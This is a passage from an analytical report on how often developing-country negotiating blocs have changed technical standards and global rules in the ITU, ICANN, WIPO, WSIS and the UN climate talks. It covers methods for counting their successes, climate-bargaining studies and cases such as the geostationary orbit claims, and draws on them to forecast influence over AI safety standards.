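# How often developing-country coalitions have changed technical standards and global rules, and what that implies for AI safety

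## Developing-country blocs and the bodies they negotiate in

Developing countries often negotiate as blocs in the international bodies that set technical standards and global rules. These blocs are made up mainly of low- and middle-income states that agree on a common position and argue for it together. Some are permanent, like the Group of 77, which 77 governments founded in 1964, while others form around a single issue. Over six decades, blocs have made demands about telephone charges, patents, the internet's address system and money for climate damage. Some demands led to a binding rule, others to a new fund, a forum or supportive wording in a declaration, and many led to nothing.

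Governments and companies are now writing AI safety standards, which are agreed specifications for managing or testing the risks of AI systems. They are also working out evaluation regimes, which specify what tests an advanced AI model undergoes, who runs them, and what happens after the result. Most poorer states build no advanced models but will have to live with whatever rules emerge. There is little evidence from AI on whether these states can shape the rules, because the relevant bodies are young and few disputes in them have ended. A forecaster therefore does better to start from how often blocs have succeeded in similar efforts elsewhere, then adjust for what is different about AI.

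The evidence in this report comes from five bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations (UN) agency for telecommunications and radio spectrum. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the UN agency for patents, copyright and related rights. The fifth is the UN climate negotiations.

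### Standards, treaty rules and how a voluntary text comes to bind

The shipping container is an example of a technical standard. In the mid-1950s Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, began moving freight in steel boxes that fitted trucks, trains and ships. The cost of shipping fell by at least 25 percent, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*. McLean licensed his patents for free to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and in 1965 ISO codified the box's dimensions, strength, stacking rules and locks.

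The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, defines a technical standard roughly as a specification that a recognised body approves for common and repeated use and that nobody has to follow. It calls a compulsory product rule a "technical regulation". The World Bank sorts standards into those that make measurements comparable, those that make things fit together, and those that set a minimum quality. Shipping container standards belong mostly to the second group. An AI safety standard would mostly concern quality and measurement, for instance by specifying how two laboratories should test the same model so that they get the same result.

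Government delegates negotiate treaties, and only the states that ratify a treaty are bound by it under international law. Technical standards are written by committees of experts, many of them employed by companies, and create no legal duty for anyone. A standard can still constrain a poor country more than a treaty does, because a government can decline to ratify a treaty, but its exporters cannot decline a specification their customers insist on.

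A voluntary standard can become compulsory in several ways. The simplest is for a legislature or ministry to cite it in a law. Something similar happens internationally. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* explains that the ITU's radio Recommendations are voluntary but become binding once the Radio Regulations, a treaty, incorporate them by reference.

Trade law also pushes governments to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet the government's goal. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that serves a legitimate aim such as safety and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a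 complaining country has to prove otherwise. Article 5.4 sets a similar rule for procedures for testing and certifying products, the part of the agreement closest to AI evaluations. These duties are enforced only when another member complains. The agreement also covers only products, and it is unsettled whether an AI model that customers use over the internet counts as one.

Governments can also use procurement to spread standards. In 1961 the Republic of Korea introduced a certification mark for goods that met its industrial standards and gave certified goods preference in government purchasing, which drove firms to adopt the standards. A 1962 export inspection law also put legal pressure on exporters by tying their prospects abroad to compliance.

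Market pressure also makes standards hard to ignore. A shipper can legally use a container of a different size, but will struggle to find a crane or railway wagon that takes it. The World Bank estimates that nontariff measures such as labelling and safety-testing requirements, most of them linked to standards, now affect nearly 90 percent of world trade, up from 15 percent in the late 1990s. Compliance and certification can cost a firm in a low- or middle-income country as much as $425,000. Yet developing countries sit, on average, on fewer than a third of the ISO committees that write the specifications.

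### The standing blocs and the issue groups

The largest bloc, the Group of 77, dates its founding to 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, and says it exists to enhance its members' "joint negotiating capacity". It has kept its name while growing to 134 countries, which hold about 80 percent of the world's population (World Economic Forum, 2023). The chair rotates every year between Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and Uruguay holds it in New York in 2026. The group has chapters in the cities where UN bodies sit, but none for ISO or ICANN. At the ITU, poorer states work mostly through regional organisations of telecommunications ministries and regulators.

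The climate talks have the most elaborate system of blocs, with 16 official negotiating groups. The UN climate convention's (UNFCCC's) *List of Negotiating Groups* lists the members of nearly all of them. The African Group has 54 states, which all belong to the Group of 77 and make up 40 percent of its members. African states run similar groups at WIPO and the ITU. The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, has 39 members, 35 of which are full members of the Group of 77.

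The least developed countries are the only standing bloc with formal membership criteria. The United Nations keeps the list, based on income, health and education, and economic vulnerability, and a country that leaves it is said to "graduate". Laos graduated on 24 November 2026, leaving 43 countries, 13 of them on the path to graduation, according to the WTO (2026). Thirty-two of the 43 are African.

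Issue groups bring together states that want the same thing in one negotiation. The Coalition for Rainforest Nations has 53 members and wants forests to be central to climate policy. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group of 25 that includes China, India, Saudi Arabia and Cuba, grew out of disagreements inside the Group of 77 about how much the larger developing economies should have to do. At WIPO, the Friends of Development formed in 2004 to press a single agenda.

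These memberships overlap heavily. Sudan belongs to the Group of 77, the African Group, the Arab States, the least developed countries, the Like-Minded group and the rainforest coalition. It can press its position through several blocs, but the overlap makes it hard to tell which bloc won a concession that Sudan wanted.

### Why the members disagree

In *Party Groupings*, the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) describes the Group of 77 and China as "a diverse group with differing interests". The chair often speaks for everyone, and then the African Group, the small islands, the least developed countries and individual governments present their own positions.

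Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Maldives all belong to the Group of 77, but their interests conflict. Saudi Arabia and Qatar depend largely on oil and gas, while the Maldives wants the world to stop burning them before the sea rises much further. In the run-up to the 2015 Paris Agreement, the small islands reached a tacit understanding with the European Union and some Latin American governments, and an analysis in Dialogue Earth traced the tension between the EU and the Group of 77 to that understanding. "Developing countries are rarely unified," Jennifer Allan of the International Institute for Sustainable Development said in a VOA Africa article on the 2023 climate talks. She named the campaign for a fund to cover climate losses as an exception.

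Developing countries also have competing trade interests. As least developed countries, Bangladesh and Nepal can sell to Europe free of duties and quotas. Bangladesh was due to leave the list in November 2026 and asked for more time. In October, the UN General Assembly gave it until 24 November 2029 and approved a three-year extension for Nepal too (Xinhua, *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation*, 2026). These privileges are worth more when other exporters lack them, so a concession to all developing countries can leave the poorest relatively worse off.

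The description "poorer states" fits China, India and Brazil least well. Together with South Africa they form BASIC, a climate bloc of what the UNFCCC calls "major emerging economies". India has the world's fourth-largest economy, although its income per head is low. China's income per head is near the World Bank's high-income threshold, and Chinese companies build advanced AI models, so China would negotiate over AI safety standards partly as a government whose own firms the standards would cover. China's place in the Group of 77 is ambiguous. The climate list includes it as a member, but the World Economic Forum describes it as less than a full member, and the usual wording is "the Group of 77 and China".

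Income does not determine membership elsewhere either. Singapore and Qatar, both very rich, are in the Group of 77. Mexico and the Republic of Korea left the group after joining the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, but Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica stayed after joining. Membership reflects a political choice as much as a level of development, which is why the definition of a bloc includes the word "mainly".

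China negotiates alongside the bloc, and its influence is part of the reason others listen, so there is a case for counting their joint efforts. But a demand that succeeded because China backed it is weak evidence about what Kenya and Nepal could obtain when China is indifferent or opposed. For a forecast, it seems better to count cases with and without China's backing and record which is which.

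### Who decides in the five bodies

A decision rule is the way a body turns proposals into decisions. The five bodies differ a good deal on this.

| Body | Who votes and who else speaks | Decision rule | What its outputs bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Each of 194 member states has one vote. Companies, universities and other organisations take part in technical work without a vote | Usually consensus, but states can call a vote and a majority can carry it | The Radio Regulations bind states. Recommendations bind nobody until a law, a contract or the Regulations cite them |
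| WSIS (2003 and 2005) | Governments decided. Businesses and civil society groups could speak at set times | Consensus | Declarations and action plans with political force only |
| ICANN | A board of 16 voting directors. Governments give advice through a Governmental Advisory Committee | Board vote. Since 2016 the board needs 60 percent to reject advice on which governments have reached consensus | Contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names |
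| WIPO | Each member state has one vote. Accredited organisations speak as observers | Consensus by custom, although the rules allow votes | Treaties bind the states that ratify them. Recommendations bind nobody |
| UN climate negotiations | Nearly every state, plus the European Union. Observer organisations may speak | Consensus, because the parties never agreed on a voting rule | Treaties bind the parties that ratify them. Most conference decisions carry political force |

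The same bloc has very different power under these rules. The Group of 77's members make up a little over two-thirds of the ITU's member states, so they could pass almost any proposal there if they all attended and voted together. At ICANN they have no votes on the board. Under consensus, which in UN practice means that a body adopts a text when no participant formally objects, one determined opponent can block a proposal backed by all 134 members, and a handful of members can block a proposal that everybody else wants. Consensus therefore favours states that prefer the status quo. This can suit a developing-country bloc quite well at WIPO, where richer states have often been the ones seeking new treaties. It suits the bloc much less in the climate talks, where the bloc is usually the side asking for money or emission cuts.

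Having a majority also matters less at the ITU than it seems to. The ITU's study groups, the expert committees that draft its Recommendations, may vote but usually wait for broad agreement, according to CADE's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide for civil society groups. Even if a majority adopts a Recommendation, equipment makers can ignore it.

Standards bodies use the word "consensus" more loosely than diplomats do. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core protocols, works by "rough consensus", meaning broad agreement that need not be unanimous. ISO seeks consensus first among experts and then among countries. A lone objector has far less power in a drafting committee of either organisation than at a UN conference.

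### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. The reference class is the set of cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to use in calculating that share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocs have asked for a change to a binding rule 20 times and got it 4 times. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the next such demand should start from that base rate of 20 percent. Suppose also that at least one major power backed the bloc in 7 of the 20 cases, including 3 of the 4 successes. If a major power backs the new demand, those 7 cases are the better reference class, and the starting estimate rises to 3 out of 7, about 43 percent. If none does, it falls to 1 out of 13, about 8 percent.

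The narrower class fits the new case better, but it rests on less evidence. A standard 95 percent interval (the Wilson interval) runs from roughly 8 to 42 percent for 4 out of 20, and from roughly 16 to 75 percent for 3 out of 7. The second range rules out very little. Each further condition shrinks the class, until the forecaster has only a single case and a hunch. There is no formula for where to stop, and careful people can stop in different places.

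It is hard to judge how closely earlier cases resemble AI. When blocs challenged the arrangements for internet names, that technology was also changing fast, and the United States government held a contract over ICANN, the company in charge. This weakens, but does not remove, the objection that the old cases aren't comparable because no earlier technology combined so few builders with such rapid change and such strong interest from national security agencies. The best match also depends on which part of AI governance is at issue. For specifications that committees draft and governments later cite in law, the ITU's voluntary Recommendations seem to be the closer precedent. For tests that companies and a few national institutes run on models before release, ICANN is probably closer, since there too most governments could advise but others decided.

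## How to count attempts and measure influence

A success rate depends on which attempts are included and what counts as success. The count here comes from this report's own coding, not a published dataset. No second coder checked it, and another careful reader would place some cases a level higher or lower.

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt is a specific demand that a bloc pressed in a named body, with a known outcome. The demand has to come from a joint proposal, submission or statement. A speech by one member counts only if the group takes up the point. The demand also has to be specific enough that a reader of the final text could tell whether the bloc got it, so "an intergovernmental body should supervise the domain name system" qualifies but "fairer internet governance" does not.

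An attempt must have a known outcome to be counted, but diplomats often refuse a request by postponing it to the next session. Leaving out every postponed demand would make blocs look more successful than they were, so a demand that has produced nothing five years after the bloc first made it counts as rejected. The code changes if the bloc gets something later.

A bloc that asks for the same thing at ten annual conferences and gets it at the tenth could be counted as having one success in one attempt or one success in ten. Repeated demands in the same body count here as one attempt, because the ten requests are hardly independent. Merging them raises the success rate and hides how long success took. The time matters because a bloc that needs 25 years to win a fund would not win it by a 2030 deadline, so each attempt is listed with the year of the first request and the year of the result.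 A new attempt begins if the bloc takes its demand to another body where it is stronger, a move known as forum shifting.

A package of demands counts as more than one attempt only if the body could grant one part and refuse another. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008), a review of research on lobbying in Brussels, explains that coders need narrow issues to judge whether a group succeeded, but the more they split an issue, the harder it is to find out what the group wanted on each part.

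### Outcome levels

Each attempt receives a level from 0 to 4. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a bloc that wants developers to test AI models in African languages.

| Level | What the bloc obtained | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The standards committee drops the proposal |
| 1 | Non-binding words | A summit declaration calls testing in more languages important |
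| 2 | A new forum, fund or programme | Donors set up a fund for laboratories that write tests in Swahili and Hausa |
| 3 | A changed rule or technical specification | The standard lists languages in which a developer must run its tests |
| 4 | Changed conduct by powerful states or firms | Large developers run the tests and hold back models that fail |

Each attempt is scored at the highest level it reached. The levels measure how much changed, not how satisfied the bloc was, so a bloc that asks only for a sentence in a declaration and gets it scores 1. Because the levels are ranks, their average would mean little, and the share of attempts that reached at least a given level is more useful. The ranking is open to dispute, since a well-funded programme can do more for a poor country than a specification that nobody follows. Level 4 requires evidence about behaviour, which is often missing,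 so the count probably has too few cases at that level.

### Blocks and lapsed results

A block is an attempt to stop someone else's proposal, and is counted separately from other attempts. It succeeds if the body does not adopt the proposal within five years. Blocking is easier under consensus, so a combined success rate would be misleading. For example, if coalitions succeeded in 8 of 10 blocks and 4 of 20 other attempts, the combined rate would be 40 percent, compared with 80 percent for blocks and 20 percent for other attempts. The combined rate would also change with the number of blocks on the list.

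Measured influence can also depend on the reversion point, the situation that continues if nobody agrees. According to *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a methods paper on EU lobbying, assessments of who succeeded change depending on whether the researcher takes this point into account. Suppose a bloc wants 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, the current rule sits at 20, and richer states propose 0. The bloc blocks the proposal and the rule stays at 20. The bloc is 80 points short of its goal, so it looks like it lost, but it prevented a 20-point drop.

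Because the window is five years, a coalition that only delays a text until the sixth year is counted as having blocked it. Proposals also fail for reasons unrelated to the coalition, so a failed proposal counts as blocked only if the coalition formally opposed it.

Some results lapse because a fund runs out of money, a forum's mandate expires, or a later conference rewrites the rule. Each such case keeps the highest level it reached and is marked with the year it lapsed. The main rate includes lapsed results, and the marks can be used to calculate a stricter rate that does not count them as successes.

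### The attribution problem

Suppose a bloc asks for a clause, the United States wants the same clause, and the body adopts it. The attempt counts as a success, but it isn't evidence of influence if the text would have been the same without the bloc. Official accounts can also make influence harder to judge. In talks on corporate tax, they credited lower-income countries with a change that negotiators, in interviews, attributed to Argentina and other large emerging economies.

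A forecaster who wants to know whether an AI safety standard will contain some clause can use the raw success rate, provided the new demand has backers similar to those of past demands. A ministry deciding whether to send three people to the meetings needs to know what their presence would add, which can't be worked out from the raw rate. The count therefore includes, for each attempt, whether the United States, the European Union or China supported the demand before the decision. This is a crude control, because it doesn't show what the backer would have done alone, and sometimes the coalition persuaded the backer.

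Political scientists have two main remedies. The first is process tracing, in which a researcher uses documents and interviews to reconstruct, step by step, what the group wanted, whom it approached, how those people responded, and how much of the request survived into the text. Maria Green Cowles used this method to study the part that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, played in the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that launched the European single market. She relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing.

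Dür argues that process tracing tends to underestimate influence. Lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence, and a strict researcher may treat a gap as proof that nothing happened. The method also lacks a standard for judging how much influence a group had. In one case study, an oil companies' forum successfully opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills, but the researcher judged it not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Most of a bloc's requests to a standards body are technical, so the same reasoning would discount its successes there.

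The other remedy, preference attainment, compares what an actor asked for with what the parties agreed, without examining how they reached agreement. It can detect influence that left no trace in the documents, and it works for hundreds of cases. Dür expects it to overestimate influence because it also counts cases where the actor was lucky or a stronger party wanted the same thing. He recommends combining the two methods, but concedes that this leaves time for fewer cases and that there is no rule for handling conflicting results. A count of attempts is a coarse form of preference attainment, so it probably overstates influence.

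### Weiler's measurement of the climate talks

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, measured preference attainment, or how close countries came to what they wanted, in the UN climate talks. Over eleven months from September 2009, his team interviewed delegates from 56 countries, a delegate from the European Union and an adviser to the least developed countries. Each placed their side's position on eight issues: emission cuts by industrialised countries, targets and actions for developing countries, the use of market mechanisms, the financing of emission cuts, the allocation of that money, the financing of adaptation to climate change, the allocation of adaptation money, and the checking of what countries report.

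Nearly all the issues ran on a scale from 0 to 100. On adaptation finance, 0 meant voluntary payments by the private sector and 100 meant mandatory payments of around $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. Weiler then located the Cancún Agreements of December 2010 on the same scales and scored each country on each issue:

score = (1 − |position − outcome| ÷ largest possible distance) × 100

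If the outcome sits at 60, the largest possible distance is 60, for a country that started at 0. A country that started at 90 is 30 points away, half the maximum, so it scores 50. The 58 respondents and eight issues could have produced 464 scores, but Weiler obtained 382 because some delegates skipped questions.

A plain average of these scores would mislead, since a delegation may care about only one or two issues. Weiler's second measure therefore weights each issue by its salience, or importance to the country. An issue's weight is its share of the country's statements reported in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a daily record of the talks, which his team coded for 90 negotiating days between December 2007 and December 2009. For countries that seldom spoke, half of the weight came from the statements of their main negotiating group, so for many small states the measure partly reflects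 the group's priorities. The overall score is the square root of the weighted sum of squared issue scores. A country that scores 100 on one issue and 20 on another gets about 90 overall if the first issue has 80 percent of the weight, and about 48 if it has 20 percent. The measure leaves out two of the eight issues, both on allocation, because they lacked weights.

Weiler then ran regressions to find out which countries did better. The main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, were these:

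| Factor | Points on the score for one issue | Points on the overall weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy (log of GDP) | 3.79 (1.01) | 5.91 (1.44) |
| Vulnerability to climate change, per index point | 4.99 (1.97) | 5.11 (2.39) |
| Share of world emissions, per percentage point | −0.76 (0.34) | −1.38 (0.43) |
| Distance from the average position, per point | −0.91 (0.15) | −0.74 (0.16) |
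| Delegation size, per delegate | 0.01 (0.08) | −0.03 (0.09) |

The first GDP coefficient means that a country with twice the GDP of another scores about 2.6 points higher on an issue. The gap between the smallest and largest economies in the sample is about 45 points. The most vulnerable country scores 16 points higher than the least vulnerable, which offsets only part of the disadvantage of having a small economy. The vulnerability result is also less certain than the GDP result, since on the overall score it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Sending a larger delegation made no detectable difference once Weiler controlled for GDP. Threats and other hard tactics did not help either, though cooperative tactics seemed to help on issues that mattered a great deal to the country. All the factors together explain 14 percent of the variation in the issue scores.

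In Weiler's ranking of overall scores, the top sixteen places went to the European Union and fifteen countries outside the Group of 77, with New Zealand first at 95. Ethiopia was the group's highest-ranked member, in seventeenth place with 62.7. Averaging his figures gives about 36 points for the 36 countries that now belong to the group, excluding China, and about 65 for the 19 countries outside it. China scored 48.9. These scores are for individual states, not for demands that a bloc pressed together, so they don't translate into a success rate, but it would be odd if a bloc did well while most of its members did this badly.

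The scores by issue fit the case for counting blocks separately. On targets and actions for developing countries, fourteen countries got the highest possible score. Eleven of them were China or members of the Group of 77, many of which were resisting obligations. On emission cuts by industrialised countries, which poorer states were demanding, the average score was only 33.8, and Bolivia came last.

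These figures have several limitations. The talks continued after Cancún. Only one delegate answered for each country, although the answers correlated with written submissions at 0.92, 0.70 and 0.69 on the three issues where Weiler could compare them. Countries that lost at Cancún may also have received compensation elsewhere. Bolivia did badly there, but the UN General Assembly had already recognised access to clean water as a human right, which Bolivia had long wanted.

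The United States scored 15.4, near the bottom, which is the most revealing anomaly in the results. One reason is that the Cancún text promised that developed countries would jointly mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, which was far from the American position. Weiler expected the United States to provide only a small proportion of that money. The promise counts as a defeat for the United States under a measure based on texts, even if American conduct hardly changes. This difference between text and conduct separates the lower outcome levels from level 4.

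Asking participants which parties had won would not have settled the matter. When Weiler's team asked a Canadian delegate, the delegate replied that all parties should be "somewhere in the mid-point of your scale".

### Extreme and moderate positions

Weiler thought the penalty for extreme positions was probably his strongest finding, but part of it seems to come from his scoring formula. Suppose the current rule sits at 20, a bloc demands 100, a reluctant state wants 30 and the parties settle on 50. The formula gives the bloc 0 and the reluctant state 60, although the rule has moved 30 points in the bloc's direction. Compromises tend to land near the middle, so a party that starts far from the middle ends up far from the compromise, whether or not it had influence. Dür had already noticed this problem in a related method, which rated the United States well below the European Union and Japan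 in the negotiations on the 1992 climate convention. Outcome levels avoid this distortion because they record what changed, regardless of the opening demand.

Genovese (2013), in *States' Interests at the Climate Change Negotiations*, raised other objections to Weiler's study. Weiler gave no reason to think that his 56 countries represented the whole conference. The positions came from interviews and the salience weights from a third party's reports, and the dates they covered only partly overlap. Experts chose the eight issues, and Weiler did not test whether delegates thought of them as separate. Genovese instead coded the national reports that the climate convention requires, for more than 90 countries in two periods, 2001–04 and 2008–11. This avoids the problem of countries that choose to stay silent, but the reports are technical documents, so the coding has to infer bargaining positions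 from them.

Genovese's results on strategy differ from Weiler's. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Genovese (2013) reported that a poor country with moderate preferences gains by joining the larger group of countries that agree, but that vulnerable countries that care intensely about particular issues do better with extreme positions, which tilt the bargain towards them. Her findings and Weiler's are compatible if extreme positions hurt countries on average but help a minority with a few urgent priorities. For a small-island bloc, the result for that minority is more relevant than the average.

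The source of vulnerable states' leverage is also in dispute. One of the bargaining models in *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) gives vulnerable countries less power because they need a deal more. *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations* (Genovese, 2020) attributes weak states' influence to moral authority that strong states grant them, not to the importance that weak states jointly attach to climate issues. On that account, a win on moral grounds still depends on opinion and politics inside richer countries, and a bloc can't simply use the same method on a subject where people in those countries feel no responsibility.

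Researchers need to explain a country's opening position before treating it as a measure of what the country wants. Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, found that a country's vulnerability, power and democratic status were among the best predictors of its position, while its international connections seemed not to matter. Democracies did not commit to substantial emission cuts but were more willing than other states to pay for projects elsewhere. If power affects a country's opening position as well as how much it achieves in the negotiation, comparing that position with the result captures only part of power's effect.

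### Which way the missing cases push the rate

The list of attempts is a biased sample of what poorer states wanted. Scholars and campaigners write about famous wins, while a defeat in committee may leave one line in the minutes, and this pushes the measured success rate up. With 5 successes in 20 known attempts the rate is 25 percent, and adding ten forgotten defeats would bring it down to 17. Quiet successes in technical committees also go unrecorded, which offsets some of this bias. Dür observes that case studies favour contentious decisions that get a lot of public attention. The best way to reduce these biases is to follow every proposal submitted to a meeting through to its outcome. The count here relies mostly on published accounts, so it probably contains too many celebrated cases.

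Delegations often don't make weak demands that they expect others to refuse outright, so those demands are never counted. This also makes the measured success rate higher than it would be for a randomly chosen wish. The bias has less effect on forecasts about a demand that a bloc has already made, since that demand has passed through the same selection, but it badly distorts forecasts about something that campaigners merely hope a bloc will ask for.

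Blocs also lower their demands in advance. A group that wants a binding rule but asks for a study is more likely to get all it asked for, which raises the share of requests fully met. It also lowers the share of attempts that reach level 3, the top outcome level, because a request for a study is unlikely to produce a changed rule. Exaggerated opening bids, such as a demand for ten times the money a bloc would accept, lower the share of requests fully met.

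The other side also adjusts its proposals. Dür gives the example of the European Commission, which is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. A powerful state may likewise leave out a clause that it expects the Group of 77 to refuse. Because the clause is never proposed, there is nothing to block, and a count of blocks misses the coalition's influence. Nobody knows how often this happens.

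The measured success rate for non-binding words and new funds is probably too high, because forgotten defeats, demands that were never formally proposed and modest requests all raise it. For changed rules, modest requests lower the rate while the other two factors raise it, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

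## Majority votes at the International Telecommunication Union

The ITU is where a bloc of poorer states has its best chance of winning by numbers alone. Every four years, governments hold a plenipotentiary conference that sets the agency's budget and programme and elects its leaders. Separate world radio conferences revise the Radio Regulations, the treaty on frequencies and satellite orbits. Very occasionally, governments also meet to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a much shorter treaty on cross-border telephone and data traffic.

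Each member state has one vote at all of these conferences, and a proposal passes if more than half of the delegations present and voting support it. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the proposal. Only amendments to the ITU's Constitution have a higher threshold, two-thirds of the accredited delegations that can vote. A state loses its vote while it owes two years' contributions or more, which tends to affect poor states most. The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, attends plenipotentiary conferences as an observer, with no vote and few chances to speak.

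Delegates mostly use their votes to choose people. At the November 2026 conference in Doha, they re-elected the American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). A small state's vote counts as much as a large state's, so candidates court small states. In ComNews' *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026), the editor of a Russian trade publication described up to six campaign receptions a day. About a thousand delegates came to Russia's lunch, but Russia failed to regain the seats on the ITU Council and the Radio Regulations Board that it had lost in 2022.

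Votes on policy are rare. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 179 states in Doha adopted their programme by consensus. The possibility of a vote still affects bargaining, because a delegation that expects to lose has a reason to settle beforehand.

### Reservations and refusal to sign

A government that loses a vote on part of a treaty can attach a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept that part as binding. Under the ITU's Convention, delegations should try to go along with the majority as far as possible, but they face no penalty if they don't. In its timetable for Doha, ITU (2026) placed declarations and reservations after the approval of the final texts and before the signing, so a government on the losing side would know the final wording before it chose a response.

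A government can also decline to sign the Final Acts, the conference's collected decisions. In Doha, 158 of the 179 states present signed them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Some of the other 21 were probably not protesting, since delegations sometimes leave early or lack the authority to sign.

The ITU's funding rules also limit the majority's power. Much of the UN system sets each member's contribution by a formula based largely on national income, but each ITU member state chooses its own class of contribution. The majority therefore cannot vote to charge rich members more, and a rich member that keeps losing votes can choose to pay somewhat less.

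How much a government loses by rejecting a treaty depends on the subject. A government that rejected the Radio Regulations would risk losing other states' commitment to keep clear of its frequencies, which its aircraft, ships and satellites depend on. A government loses little by staying out of the telecommunications treaty, because telephone companies can replace most of it with private contracts. This difference seems to explain much of why the same voting rule produced a lasting result on satellites and a split treaty on telephone and internet traffic.

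### The equatorial states' claim to the geostationary orbit

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it appears fixed from the ground and a dish can point at it without moving. Most communications satellites of the 1970s used this geostationary orbit. Satellites using the same frequencies have to stay a few degrees apart, so the number of useful positions is limited.

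In December 1976, representatives of eight equatorial countries (Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire) met in Bogotá. They declared that the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territories belonged to them and that anyone placing a satellite there needed their permission. They also declared that the parts above the high seas were the common heritage of mankind.

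The eight states' legal argument was cleverer than its reputation suggests. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate outer space but does not define where it begins. The eight argued that the geostationary orbit is a natural resource of the Earth, and not part of outer space, because it exists only through the Earth's gravity and rotation. The UN had already recognised that states have sovereignty over their natural resources. The argument from gravity is weak because the mass of the whole planet, Canada's share as well as Ecuador's, holds a satellite in its orbit, and the Earth's gravity also keeps the Moon in orbit. None of the eight could have enforced the claim.

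Several equatorial states repeated the claim in a declaration attached to the final acts of the ITU's 1977 conference on broadcasting satellites. The United States, Western Europe and the Soviet Union did not accept it, and it never came near a majority. But in 1982 the plenipotentiary conference in Nairobi amended the ITU's treaty article on fair access to the orbit to require states to take account of developing countries' special needs and of the "geographical situation of particular countries", a phrase the equatorial states had sought.

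Those words are still in Article 44 of the ITU's Constitution. The treaty is binding, but the words don't require any state to do anything in particular, so the attempt gets a 1 rather than a 3. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as part of the country.

### Guaranteed orbital positions

The rest of the developing world had a more practical concern. Poorer governments feared that by the time they could afford a satellite, the good orbital positions over their part of the world would be full. Under the ITU's normal procedure, a government announces a planned satellite, negotiates with the governments whose satellites might suffer interference, and then registers its frequencies. Later applicants have to protect those already on the register from interference, so this "first come, first served" system suits countries that already have satellites.

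Developing countries asked for a plan that reserved an orbital position in advance for every country, whether or not it had a satellite. The 1977 conference had already drawn up such a plan for satellites that broadcast television directly to homes in most of the world outside the Americas. The United States and other satellite powers objected that reserving positions for countries with no satellites would leave scarce orbital space unused. They also argued that a fixed plan would be tied to existing technology, when better antennas were already letting satellites sit closer together.

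At the 1979 world radio conference, developing countries had enough votes to put fair access to the orbit on the agenda. The conference resolved that a later one should "guarantee in practice" such access for all countries. That later conference met in two sessions. Delegates decided what to plan and by what method in 1985, and drew up the plan in 1988.

Each country received at least one orbital position, with a beam covering its own territory and 800 MHz of spectrum for the uplink and another 800 MHz for the downlink. In each direction, 300 MHz lay in the 4 and 6 to 7 GHz bands and 500 MHz in the 10 to 11 and 12 to 13 GHz bands. Satellites of the period typically had channels about 40 MHz apart, so 800 MHz had room for about 20 channels, each able to carry a television programme or roughly a thousand telephone calls, which was generous for a small country. The plan also gave each country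 an arc within which its position could shift, so that a newcomer could be added without redesigning the whole plan.

The satellite powers accepted this because they gave up little. The 1979 conference had only recently allocated these bands to this kind of satellite service, and few operators used them. Satellites already planned or operating there kept their place. The heavily used bands stayed under first come, first served, with some easier procedures for newcomers. The alternative was a vote on planning all the bands, including those in which American and European companies had invested, and the developing countries might have won it. If rich states had then refused to accept the result, their own satellites would have remained in a register whose rules they had rejected. The threat of a majority vote therefore appears to have won concessions, but only in bands the satellite powers could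 spare.

Few of the reserved positions have led to working satellites. A satellite and its launch cost a few hundred million dollars, and most small countries have too little traffic to justify buying one when they can rent capacity from an existing operator. Governments with satellite industries also filed for additional systems in the same bands, as the plan's rules allowed, which made some unused national positions harder to use. Governments rewrote the plan's technical parameters in 2007, and in 2019 they created a special procedure, Resolution 170, for countries that still had no satellite network under the plan.

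Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, did better under the first-come system that the plan was meant to correct. Around 1990 it applied for sixteen orbital positions. After protests from Intelsat, then the main international satellite operator, it kept six and leased them out.

The attempt scores 3 because governments changed a binding rule that is still in force. The plan came nine years after the mandate. The attempt falls short of a 4 because the powerful states kept using the orbit much as before.

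### A development sector

In 1982 the ITU mostly wrote technical Recommendations and managed frequencies. Its poorer members wanted telecommunications development to be a purpose of the agency too, with staff and money from the regular budget. Several rich governments preferred to leave aid to the UN's development programme and voluntary donations.

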